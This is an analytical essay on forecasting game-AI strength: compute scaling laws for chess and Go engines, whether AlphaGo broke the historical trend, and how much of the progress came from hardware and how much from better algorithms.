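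| Study | Game | Compute counted | Elo per tenfold | Exponent | Doubling compute multiplies odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | Chess | Playing | 242 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| Thompson and colleagues | Go | Playing | 246 | 0.62 | 1.5 |
| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four, Pentago | Training | 220 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| Jones | Hex | Training | 500 | 1.25 | 2.4 |

The values in the first three rows are all near 0.6, but it is too early to call this a universal constant. Two of the rows count compute during play and include the effects of decades of better programming, while the other counts compute during training. Neumann and Gros put more emphasis on the existence of the power law than on the value of its exponent, which could change with the training settings.

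Hex does not fit the pattern. By their calculation, Jones's data imply an exponent of about 1.3, more than double their own, and they don't know why. The games differ, and Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider, while they changed only the width. Jones's summary, that a player with twice the compute wins about two thirds of the time, corresponds to an exponent of exactly 1. He liked the two-thirds figure because it matches a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as they have compute and the highest number wins. A slope of 500 points implies a score closer to 70%, so the match is not exact, and he cautioned that it might be a coincidence.

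Returns to compute look poor when the exponent is below 1, because the odds of winning then grow more slowly than compute. In Hex the exponent is above 1, so a program with twice the compute more than doubles its odds.

Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to the rating itself. They got an exponent of 0.05 for both games, which they compared with values of 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of physical capital on national economies. This exponent is much less useful than the exponent of 0.6 for the odds because Elo ratings have no natural zero, so adding a constant to every rating would change the 0.05 but not the 0.6.

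### Why the line is straight, and where it breaks

The b^d argument explains why search should have logarithmic returns, but not why training should. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) looked for an explanation in how often different positions occur. Zipf's law is best known from language, where the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Neumann and Gros found that positions in Connect Four and Pentago follow nearly the same rule because the games branch. Every game passes through the starting position, fewer pass through any given position after one move, and fewer still pass through any given position after two.

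If a network learns common positions first, each increase in its size lets it learn positions that occur in fewer games, so the gains shrink in a regular way. The networks did make smaller errors on common positions, even though those come early in the game and take a conventional solver the longest to work out. When Neumann and Gros changed how randomly the networks chose moves, the frequency curve changed, and the exponent for network size changed with it. They don't yet have a complete theory connecting frequencies to Elo ratings, so this explanation is promising rather than established.

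The same study shows how extrapolation can fail. In checkers and Oware, an African game of capturing seeds, ratings rose steadily with network size and then fell, so that the largest networks played worse than mid-sized ones. The trend among the smaller networks gave no reason to expect this. The networks had not reached perfect play, since Oware networks trained with other settings got higher ratings. Neumann and Gros suspect the cause is how these games end. Pieces leave the board until few remain, so many different games reach the same endings. The largest Oware network kept improving on those endings but became less accurate on the openings, which matter more. Chess and Go games don't converge in this way, so they may avoid this problem.

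A more ordinary reason for the trend to break is that strength has a ceiling at perfect play. In Connect Four, the straight line held until the networks were within about ten rating points of a perfect solver, so a forecaster watching only the ratings would have seen steady progress almost to the end. Nobody knows how far the best chess and Go programs are from perfect play.

### If compute slows, the rating line bends

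Under this theory, the yearly rating gain equals the points gained per tenfold increase in compute times the number of tenfold increases a year, plus the points that better programs add at constant compute. Chess had 0.14 tenfold increases a year. If that rate halved, so that compute doubled every 4.3 years, compute would add 17 points a year instead of 34, and on the regression's figures the total gain would fall from 37.6 points to about 21. If compute stopped growing, the gain would be less than 4 points a year. The CCRL record suggests that better programs would make these declines considerably smaller. The slower gains of recent Stockfish versions on Pohl's list don't test these predictions, because he runs every version on a single processor thread.

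Forecasting strength therefore requires forecasting compute, which depends on money as well as chips. Gaining 100 points takes about 2.6 times the compute, which is affordable. Gaining 1,000 takes nearly 14,000 times as much, and the cost would rise by the same factor unless chips got cheaper. Thompson and colleagues expect progress to slow in many fields for this reason as Moore's law ends.

Spending has not followed a smooth curve either. By their estimates, the cost of chess hardware peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997, then fell because the world champion had been beaten and nobody needed a supercomputer for that any more. In Go, it peaked in 2008, when the developers of the program MoGo borrowed supercomputers, and again in 2016 with AlphaGo. A forecaster in 2007 who extended the trend in chip prices would have missed both Go peaks.

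## The case that new methods break the trend: AlphaGo

AlphaGo ran on far more hardware than earlier Go programs, but it also chose its moves in a new way. Go programs had gained about a stone a year for decades, then went from strong amateur play to beating the best professional in the world within about two years. People who doubt that trends can forecast AI often cite this episode. If one new method can produce many years' worth of ordinary progress, a trend fitted to older programs will give wrong forecasts when accurate ones matter most.

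### Judging positions by playing them out

The first Go program dates from 1968. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, programs had probably overtaken human beginners by 1987, though there is little evidence from the early years. Chess methods worked poorly in Go because it has too many possible moves for a deep search and nobody had written good rules for scoring its positions.

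Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, avoids this problem. To judge a position, the engine plays many games from it to the end, called rollouts, using quick, partly random moves, and averages the results. If Black wins 60% of the rollouts, the position probably favors Black. The engine also keeps a tree of the moves it has tried. It returns most often to branches that have done well, with a bonus for those it has seldom visited, so it gradually spends more of its search on promising moves. It then plays the move it has explored most.

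Thompson and colleagues note that Monte Carlo tree search soon brought a program to 1 dan on a small 9×9 board. Its effect on the full board was also large. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe a tournament that DeepMind ran between Go programs. GnuGo, which used the best search methods from before 2006, had a rating of 431, while Crazy Stone, a leading commercial program built on Monte Carlo tree search, had 1929. That gap of about 1,500 points is larger than the gap between Crazy Stone and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, the European champion. Hardware accounts for some of Crazy Stone's lead, since it used 32 processors and GnuGo used one. But programmers took nine years to get that much out of the method, and over those years it looked like ordinary progress, so a new method doesn't have to break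 a trend.

Progress then slowed. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat the 9-dan professional Yoshio Ishida, but only with four handicap stones. Just before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage noted in his essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the highest rank reached by programs on the KGS server had been rising more slowly in recent years.

Neural networks were already ending this slowdown when DeepMind announced AlphaGo in January 2016. That month Zen19X, an experimental version of the program Zen, briefly reached the 7-dan range on KGS, reportedly because its author had added neural networks. The best version of Darkforest, which one or two Facebook researchers had built around a neural network, reached a solid 5 dan, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier.

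### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks. One of them, the policy network, suggests moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from strong players' games on KGS until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. DeepMind then improved a copy of the network by having it play against older versions of itself. Without search, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a 2-dan program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

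The value network estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game the improved policy network played against itself. One calculation by the value network was nearly as accurate as rollouts played with that policy network and needed 15,000 times less computation. During a game, AlphaGo used the policy network to decide which branches to explore, then averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast rollout.

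In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones. It beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and a later version, Master, beat Ke Jie, then the world number one. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, won 100–0 against an earlier version that had beaten a champion, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* by Silver, Schrittwieser and Simonyan. Google DeepMind (2017) published approximate ratings for the whole series.

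| Program | Date | Approximate Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1900 |
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3100 |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3700 |
| AlphaGo Master, against Ke Jie | May 2017 | 4800 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | over 5000 |

After Rybka's leap in chess, progress paused and ratings moved back toward the old trend, but Go ratings rose another 1,900 points in the two years after AlphaGo's leap. Ratings at the top of this scale are uncertain, however. A player who wins 97% of games has about a 5% chance of winning 100 in a row, so a 100–0 result only establishes a lead of at least about 600 points.

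### Few new ideas, and a large step

As soon as the Nature paper appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, said that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He attributed this observation to the paper. He took it as further evidence that AI progress does not always follow a smooth exponential curve and that new algorithms can produce sudden jumps in competence. He also considered AlphaGo a real warning sign about AI in general, though he had never seen Deep Blue as one.

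He later argued more generally that performance can jump while ideas accumulate steadily, in a passage that Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes. A program with 19 of the 20 ideas that a later one needs doesn't necessarily have 95% of the later one's ability. Only a small part of what AlphaGo relied on was new, if one counts everything down to multiplying arrays of numbers, yet it broke the trend in Go strength. Its technical ancestors existed, he wrote, but "they wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability".

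DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo with parts removed show how much some of those ideas added to its playing strength. All the single-machine versions below could use 48 CPUs (ordinary processors) and 8 GPUs (chips that do many calculations in parallel).

| Program | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1929 | |
| AlphaGo without the value network | 2416 | 487 |
| Complete AlphaGo, one machine | 2890 | 474 |
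| Complete AlphaGo, many machines | 3140 | 250 |

On DeepMind's scale, one amateur rank is worth about 230 points, so the value network added about two ranks. It was arguably the most novel part of AlphaGo, since other teams already had policy networks and several DeepMind researchers had published one in 2015. The gain supports Yudkowsky's point that a single further idea can matter a great deal, but two ranks is far less than a decade of progress. The size of each step also depends on the order in which the parts are added. AlphaGo with neither network scored only 1457, well below Crazy Stone.

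### Was it a decade ahead?

The Nature paper doesn't contain the observation that Yudkowsky attributed to it. Silver and colleagues wrote that a program's victory over a professional was "previously thought to be at least a decade away". They were describing people's expectations, and cited three articles, from 2000, 2002 and 2014, rather than a trend line. Anyone who thought in 2000 or 2002 that such a win was at least ten years away was right.

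The size of the break can still be estimated with the method that AI Impacts uses for technology in general. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), Katja Grace and her colleagues compare each new data point with the one before it:

discontinuity in years = (new value − previous value) / past yearly gain − years elapsed.

If a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in 5 years, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

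Crazy Stone and the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui both date from 2015, so the time between them hardly affects the comparison. On DeepMind's scale, neighboring amateur ranks are 230 points apart, so the 1,211-point difference between the programs is about 5.3 ranks. Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 84 points a year on the European Go Federation's scale, where neighboring amateur ranks are 100 points apart, which is 0.84 ranks a year. At that rate, 5.3 ranks is a little over six years of progress, and at Grace's stone a year, it is about five. Dividing 1,211 by 84 gives about 14 years, which would seem to support Yudkowsky, but that calculation mixes the two scales.

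The handicap results support the lower figure. Crazy Stone received four stones, which were worth three free moves under DeepMind's rules, and the single-machine AlphaGo won 77% of the games. That is roughly the score expected from a lead of one rank beyond the handicap. The version that ran on many machines won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, which adds about one more rank, for a total lead of five ranks over Crazy Stone.

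In October 2015, AlphaGo was about five or six years ahead of the long-run trend. A forecaster who had fitted only the slower years just before AlphaGo, at, say, half a rank a year, would have put it more than ten years ahead. By October 2017, AlphaGo Zero was about 3,100 points, or 13 ranks, above Crazy Stone, which puts it about eleven years ahead even at a rank a year. The eleven-year estimate relies on extending the amateur rank scale far beyond the best human players, where nobody knows what a rank would mean.

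### Brundage's reply

Miles Brundage, who studied AI policy and forecasting, agreed that AlphaGo was impressive but argued that the advance was smaller and less sudden after adjusting for the resources behind it. He saw Crazy Stone as the record for a small team with little hardware and AlphaGo as the record for a large team with a lot of hardware, so calling the difference between them a jump mixes two trends.

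Brundage estimated that 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, far more than on any earlier Go program he knew of. He found no other program that used more than about 36 CPUs, while the largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. The smallest version, with 48 CPUs and one GPU, was rated only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, and he suspected that it might not have been stronger than the newest Zen19X.

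DeepMind's numbers mostly support him. The smallest version of AlphaGo had a rating of 2181, 252 points above Crazy Stone. That is a lead of about one rank and an expected score of 81%, so "slightly" understates the gap a little. But if the 7-dan Zen19X was one rank stronger than the 6-dan Zen in DeepMind's tournament, its rating was around 2120, nearly the same as the smallest AlphaGo's.

Darkforest is harder to fit into his account. Its largest version used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as the single-machine AlphaGo, though only 8 CPUs. It reached 5 dan, one rank below Crazy Stone, while the single-machine AlphaGo was four ranks above Crazy Stone. A program with a neural network and many GPUs could evidently still be much weaker than AlphaGo. Brundage thought a match between Darkforest and AlphaGo on equal hardware might be the best comparison, but Darkforest was offline by then.

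Brundage also wanted to adjust for data, since AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games. AlphaGo Zero later greatly weakened this argument by becoming stronger than AlphaGo without using human games. His remaining adjustment, for expertise, is hard to quantify. Several of AlphaGo's developers knew both Go and computer Go well, and he thought this knowledge had guided their choice of methods.

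His most interesting argument is that the size of a jump depends partly on when someone combines the available ideas with the available hardware. Hardware alone moved AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. If DeepMind had started the project 10 or 20 years later, with the same ideas and much faster machines, Go programs might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap. With the hardware of 10 or 20 years earlier, the same ideas would probably not have produced a superhuman program.

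That explains the break but doesn't remove it. To predict when a program would beat Lee Sedol, a forecaster needed to know how strong the best program would be, whoever paid for it. An adjusted trend would have helped only if the forecaster had also foreseen that Google would put a large team and computing cluster on the problem.

### How much did the hardware buy?

Brundage's comparison can be tested against the finding that ten times the compute goes with 246 more points in Go. From the smallest AlphaGo to the largest, the number of CPUs rose 40-fold and the number of GPUs 280-fold. The expected gain is therefore between

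246 × log₁₀ 40 ≈ 394 points and 246 × log₁₀ 280 ≈ 602 points.

AlphaGo's rating rose by 987 points, from 2181 to 3168. This overall rise suggests that neural networks let AlphaGo gain much more strength from each extra machine than earlier Go programs had, though the individual results make this less convincing.

| CPUs | GPUs | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 | |
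| 48 | 2 | 2738 | 557 |
| 48 | 4 | 2850 | 112 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 | 40 |
| 428 | 64 | 2937 | 47 |
| 764 | 112 | 3079 | 142 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 | 61 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 | 28 |

More than half of the rise came from the second GPU. With only one GPU, 40 parallel search threads had to share it to run both networks, so the smallest version was probably badly unbalanced as well as small. It is therefore a poor starting point for measuring the return on hardware. From 8 GPUs upward, 35 to 40 times the hardware added 278 points, less than the 380 to 394 that the 246-point rule predicts. The smallest version also understates how well AlphaGo's methods could work on a modest computer, because one more GPU would have put it 800 points above Crazy Stone.

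The scales differ here too, because the 246 points are European points, equivalent to about 2.5 amateur ranks, or 570 points on DeepMind's scale. After conversion, the expected gain from the smallest version to the largest is roughly 900 to 1,400 points, and the observed 987 falls within that range. However, the conversion is doubtful at AlphaGo's level, because professional ranks are closer together than amateur ones.

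Comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone is more relevant, but it requires an assumption about how many CPUs equal one GPU. Suppose, for illustration, that one GPU does as much calculation as 100 CPUs. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, then had nearly 600 times Crazy Stone's compute. The rule predicts a lead of about 680 points without converting between rating scales, and about 1,570 with the conversion. The actual lead was 1,211, so AlphaGo was either about 530 points above the hardware trend or about 360 below it. For comparison, Go programs typically missed the line fitted by Thompson and colleagues by 396 European points. The available numbers are not enough to tell whether AlphaGo departed from a trend adjusted for hardware.

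The test also leaves out training, because it counts only the machines used during play. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks on 50 GPUs for about 29 days in total.

Later work suggests that more compute can add a lot of strength to a single neural-network program. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes an open reimplementation of AlphaZero in which doubling the number of rollouts per move still added about 200 points to the final model, equivalent to more than 600 points for a tenfold increase. AlphaGo gained only about 55 points per doubling of hardware beyond 8 GPUs, perhaps because machines working together lose time exchanging results.

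### Did Go jump because few people had worked on it?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who has debated the pace of progress with Yudkowsky, explains jumps by how many people are working on a problem, not by hardware. He argues that a new technology usually comes after worse versions. When many people are working on a problem and small improvements are worth money, someone builds the slightly worse version first, so performance rises in small steps. When few people are trying, a determined newcomer can pass all of them at once.

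Computer Go fits this description well. The other teams were tiny, and a stronger Go program had little commercial value. About a year before Brundage's essay, game-AI experts at one gathering generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Christiano thinks AlphaGo's jump mainly reflects how little anyone had invested before, and he expects heavily funded areas of AI to improve more smoothly. Chess, where more people competed for longer, had no jump of ten years or more in the period AI Impacts examined.

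Critics object that after any surprise, a defender of Christiano's explanation can define the field so narrowly that few people were working in it. Few people worked on computer Go, but many worked on neural networks, and Facebook was applying neural networks to Go at the same time. The explanation becomes testable if someone counts the people and money in a field before a jump and uses those counts to predict where jumps will occur.

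The economist Robin Hanson didn't regard AlphaGo as an obvious outlier. A Go program, like most software products, has a narrow range of abilities, and small teams often make uneven progress on such products. In his view, even a real jump in Go is weak evidence about systems that must do many different things well.

### How common are jumps?

AlphaGo is one case, and people remember it because it was surprising. The AI Impacts investigation is broader, covering 38 trends in fields from bridge spans to explosives. The researchers classed discontinuities of 10 to 100 years as moderate and those of at least 100 years as large. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to stand out from it.

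Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and twelve had a large, robust one. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. These proportions overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. Even among these trends, only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities.

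Of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, 13 had a discontinuity. Of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job, only two had one, and neither was large. Playing strength belongs in the second group because a Go program's main job is to win games. Six trends are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that the large discontinuities in the study are a poor guide to games.

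The results also depend on the growth curve the researchers assume, just as AlphaGo's result depended on the rating scale. Two measures of British warship size showed a total of seventeen moderate discontinuities when the researchers assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when they assumed hyperbolic growth. In image recognition, the improvement from the neural network AlexNet in 2012 was less than ten years of progress at the rate of the previous two years, although two years is a short baseline.

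AI Impacts did not complete a case study of Go. By its definitions, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui would not be a discontinuity if it was five or six years ahead of the trend, and would be a moderate one if it was fourteen years ahead. Nothing in the record puts it near the hundred years required for a large discontinuity.

### What data would settle the question

The most useful experiment would be to run the old programs on a cluster comparable to AlphaGo's, as Brundage suggested doing with Crazy Stone or Zen19X. If Crazy Stone gained 1,000 points, hardware would explain most of AlphaGo's lead, whereas a gain of 200 would mean the new method explained most of it. It would be equally useful to run AlphaGo's networks on a balanced computer costing no more than Crazy Stone's, with the same thinking time and a common set of opponents.

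DeepMind's internal records from 2014 and 2015 would show whether AlphaGo's strength rose suddenly or gradually. Issawiki asks how many designs the team tried before AlphaGo's, and how good the second-best was. If the team had a series of unpublished versions, each a little stronger than the last, that would mean outsiders saw a jump because DeepMind published only at the end. A sudden rise of several ranks when the team first combined the two networks would support Yudkowsky's view.

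An adjusted trend would also need the number of people who worked on each important Go program before 2015, and the compute each program used in training and in play. With all the ratings on one scale, a statistician could fit strength to these inputs without using AlphaGo, predict AlphaGo's rating from its own inputs, and check whether the actual rating fell outside the margin of error. But Thompson and colleagues found very little data on the compute of early Go systems, and nobody seems to have recorded how many people worked on them.

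## Hardware against better programs: which produced the gains

Nobody has run Crazy Stone on AlphaGo's cluster, but people have run similar experiments with old and new chess engines. The results matter because if faster computers produced most of the gains, forecasters can project playing strength from chip prices and budgets. If better programs produced most of them, the trend lasts only as long as researchers keep finding ideas, and steady past progress is weaker evidence that they will.

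Swapping engines between old and new computers can separate the effects of programming and hardware. The new engine's lead over the old one on an old computer measures the gain from better programming, and the old engine's improvement on a new computer measures the gain from better hardware.

### A new engine on an old computer

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested Stockfish 8, a 2016 version rated about 3,400 on recent hardware. He simulated older computers by limiting how many positions the engine could examine. He had it play 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and against older engines, then used old benchmarks to work out which computers could have examined as many positions as he had allowed.

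Stockfish 8 still had a rating of about 3,000 at the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common PC chip in 1997. It matched Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a desktop chip from 1994. Deep Blue had needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to beat him in 1997. Hippke estimated that the modern program was equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times the compute.

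A year later, Hippke (2021) repeated the experiment more carefully in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He had Stockfish 8 play a copy of itself with half the thinking time, then had that copy play one with half its time, and so on for twelve halvings. This time he found that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, whereas the PC engines of the day did not reach it until about 2006.

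His own speed measurements fit the earlier date better. A Pentium 75 from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds per move he used as his baseline. In his results, that many positions per move gives a rating of nearly 2,980. Either way, as far as human and engine ratings can be compared, a mid-1990s desktop computer could have played at roughly the champion's level with a program written twenty years later.

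### An old engine on a new computer

To test an old program on newer hardware, Hippke wanted to use a 1990s version of Fritz, but versions that old do not work with modern testing software. He instead used Rebel 6.0, which was rated 2415 on a Pentium 90. Running on a rented server with about 200 times as much compute per move, Rebel played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drawing 18 and losing the rest.

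That result puts Rebel 941 ± 63 points behind Stockfish 13. Since Stockfish 13 was rated 3630 at that speed, Rebel's rating on the server was about 2689, a gain of 274 points from hardware. The total gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the server was 1215 points, so Hippke credited 23% of it to compute and 77% to better programs. These shares are rough because the two starting ratings come from different lists.

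A gain of 274 points from 200 times the compute is about 120 points for each tenfold increase. This is about half the 242 points that Thompson and colleagues found over decades when programmers were also improving their engines.

Hippke also compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good desktop processor became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish over those years, while Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13. Better programming therefore contributed five doublings of compute and better hardware three. With 8 times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on the CCRL list, but only 30% of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish project's own tests, where versions of Stockfish play each other. Hippke tested only games lasting half a minute or less.

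Researchers have made a cleaner comparison outside games, using SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a long logical formula. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which solvers from 2019 ran on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s ran on hardware from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so twenty years of better programs helped about as much as twenty years of better machines.

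### Why the split depends on the computer

Hippke's results for Stockfish 8 show how quickly the value of extra compute falls.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Gain from the last 16-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1903 | |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 899 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 | 403 |
| 17,476,000 | 3302 | 97 |

Suppose a hypothetical older engine plays exactly like Stockfish 8 but needs 16 times as much compute to do it. Both engines run on a slow computer, where Stockfish examines 68,300 positions a move, and on a computer 256 times faster.

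| | Slow computer | Fast computer |
|---|---|---|
| Older engine | 1903 | 3205 |
| Stockfish 8 | 2802 | 3302 |

Replacing both the engine and the computer adds 1,399 points. If the owner changes the engine first, the new engine adds 899 points and the new computer adds 500, so better programming accounts for 64% of the gain. If the owner changes the computer first, it adds 1,302 points and the new engine adds only 97, or 7% of the gain. The new engine provides the same 16-fold saving in compute in both cases, but the number of points it adds depends on the starting position on the curve.

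For this reason, Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed fixing the level of play and measuring how much compute each engine needs to reach it. He offered prizes of up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. His design uses two matches. The first is played at the level the old engine reached on the hardware of its time, to measure how little compute the new engine needs to win. The second is played at the new engine's level, to measure how much compute the old engine needs to catch up.

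In the imaginary example, both matches would give a ratio of 16. Christiano suspected that real engines would give two different numbers, because programmers design each engine for the computers they expect it to run on. The new engine might win with 1% of the old hardware, for instance, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware to keep up. Better software would then account for a factor of 100, and the other factor of 100 would come from adapting the software to bigger machines. He wanted to separate the two because only the first tells a forecaster what more research would achieve if computers stayed the same. (It may understate that, since few people still try to write the best possible engine for a slow computer.)

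### Fritz, and the limits of old programs

Christiano then used graphs from Hippke to compare Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8. He concluded that modern algorithms would have let someone win that championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of well over 1,000. At the 1995 level of play, hardware therefore improved much faster than software. The 50-fold saving over twenty years means that better software halved the required compute every three and a half years.

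At the 2015 level, he thought better programs mattered more than hardware, because an old algorithm basically cannot reach modern strength however much compute it gets. Rebel's result supports him, since it stayed 941 points behind even on a fast computer. If an old engine were just a less efficient copy of a new one, as in the example, the fast computer would have brought it almost level.

It is hard to say how much of this is adaptation. Hippke found that Rebel needed about 800 times as many positions per move as Stockfish 13 to play equally well on modern settings, compared with Christiano's factor of 50. But the two comparisons used different old engines, and Stockfish 13 has a neural network that Stockfish 8 lacks. A comparison of Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13 showed little sign of adaptation. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13, and Stockfish 13 could still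 play level with about 1/27 of its compute, although the second figure rests on only ten games.

A reader of Christiano's comparison suggested a toy formula for this history:

rating = a × log(log C) + b × t,

where C is compute, t is time, and a and b are constants. If compute grows exponentially, log C grows in proportion to t, so the yearly gain is a/t + b. Hardware's part, a/t, shrinks every year, while software's part, b, stays the same. In this formula hardware dominates at first and programming dominates later. That would be bad news for anyone forecasting chess from Moore's law, but the formula came from eyeballing a graph, and nobody fitted it to the data.

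### Grace's estimate, and Rybka on equal hardware

Without swap experiments, Grace had to infer software's share of the gains in chess and Go. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), she took estimates of how much a doubling of hardware adds and credited software with the rest. Chess forums put the gain from doubling a processor's speed at about 60 points. If speed doubles every two years, hardware supplies about 30 of the usual 50 points a year, which leaves 20 for better programs.

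Across the six fields Grace studied, which also included factoring large numbers and simulating physics, algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of the total gain. She warned that such estimates are probably optimistic, since people tend to write about problems on which progress has been fast.

Grace also compared versions of Rybka on CCRL's hardware-adjusted ratings. Rybka 1.1 had 2892 and Rybka 4.1 had 3102, a gain of 210 points from software alone (her text says 204). By 2013 the best engine on the same number of processors, a version of Komodo, was 256 points above Rybka 1.1, which had led in 2006. That is about 37 points a year without faster hardware. The same ratings cast doubt on an older claim that search depth explained all the progress from 1978 to 1989, at 200 points a ply, because it would mean that programmers contributed almost nothing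 for eleven years.

Grace found that a sixfold increase in speed added about 260 points to mid-strength Go programs and much less to stronger ones. Her data end before neural networks changed how Go programs work. Since then, the amount of computation used in training has been the more useful measure.

### The falling cost of training a Go program

Developers can use more training compute or a better training method to improve a Go program that learns by playing itself. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, focused mostly on improving the method. Wu's program, KataGo, uses AlphaZero's method with a series of changes.

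| Program | Machines used in training | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs for several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | at most 28 GPUs for 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

TPU-years and GPU-years are not the same unit, because TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks. KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the training compute, on the same kind of GPU.

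Some of the saving came from using compute where it improved the network most. Learning to judge positions benefits from many quick games, because each game gives only one result, but learning to choose moves requires careful searches. KataGo therefore searched thoroughly on a quarter of its turns, trained only on those, and played the other turns quickly to finish more games.

Another change let KataGo's network learn more from each game by training it to predict who will own each point on the board at the end, as well as who will win. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the final ownership shows that the mistake was in that corner, which the result alone would not show.

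These gains extend an earlier fall in the compute needed for training. Hernandez and Brown estimated how much less compute newer programs needed to match older ones. They found that efficiency rose faster in Go, from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero, than in image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. But the Go data cover only a few programs over about two years, too short a period to establish a doubling time. Some of KataGo's methods also depend on the game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) still describes KataGo as the closest precedent for training on a small budget, but says chess may need a different balance between quick games and careful searches.

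Even with large savings of this kind, the result still depends on hardware. A commenter under Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, running on a single processor core and evaluating about one position per move, had reached 5 dan on an online server, a rank that old engines could not reach even on large clusters. In a simple swap experiment, the whole difference would count as a software gain, but the commenter attributed it mainly to hardware because faster machines had made it practical to train the network.

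### What more research bought Stockfish

If better programs produce much of the progress, a forecaster needs to know how progress responds to research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated this from Stockfish's development record between 2013 and 2024. They converted rating gains into efficiency, A, meaning how much less compute Stockfish needs to play equally well. On their conversion, 99 points count as halving the compute. For research effort, I, they used the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network of computers on which the project tries out proposed changes. They then fitted an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

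(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and θ is a constant. A larger β means improvements become harder to find as the program gets better. A larger λ means extra effort speeds up progress more. The ratio r = λ/β gives the long-run return. If effort grows by 10% a year, efficiency eventually grows by about r × 10% a year.

Their best estimates were β = 0.476 and λ = 0.392, so r is about 0.82, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the growth of efficiency, 55% a year, by the growth of testing, 23%, would have given 2.4, nearly three times the fitted estimate. That division assumes efficiency has reached its long-run growth rate, while the fitted model implies that Stockfish was still making the easier gains of its early years.

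The estimates imply that research effort has to grow exponentially to keep ratings rising in a straight line. If the amount of testing stayed constant, efficiency would eventually grow only in proportion to time raised to the power 1/β, which is about 2.1. The rating would then rise by about 210 points each time the project's age doubled, so the gains would shrink each year.

Even if testing grew by 23% a year, efficiency would grow in the long run by 0.82 × 23%, or about 19% a year. That is 27 points a year on the developers' scale, compared with 79 over the period studied. The gains the developers announced from Stockfish 16 to Stockfish 19 averaged about 43 points a year, so progress has slowed, but not yet by as much as the equation implies.

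The 2020 switch to a neural network is the hardest part of the record to model. Erdil and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for sudden jumps, but it rarely produced one that large in simulations. When they tested how well the model predicted the last fifth of the data, they deliberately kept the 2020 jump in the part used for fitting, which a forecaster in 2019 could not have done.

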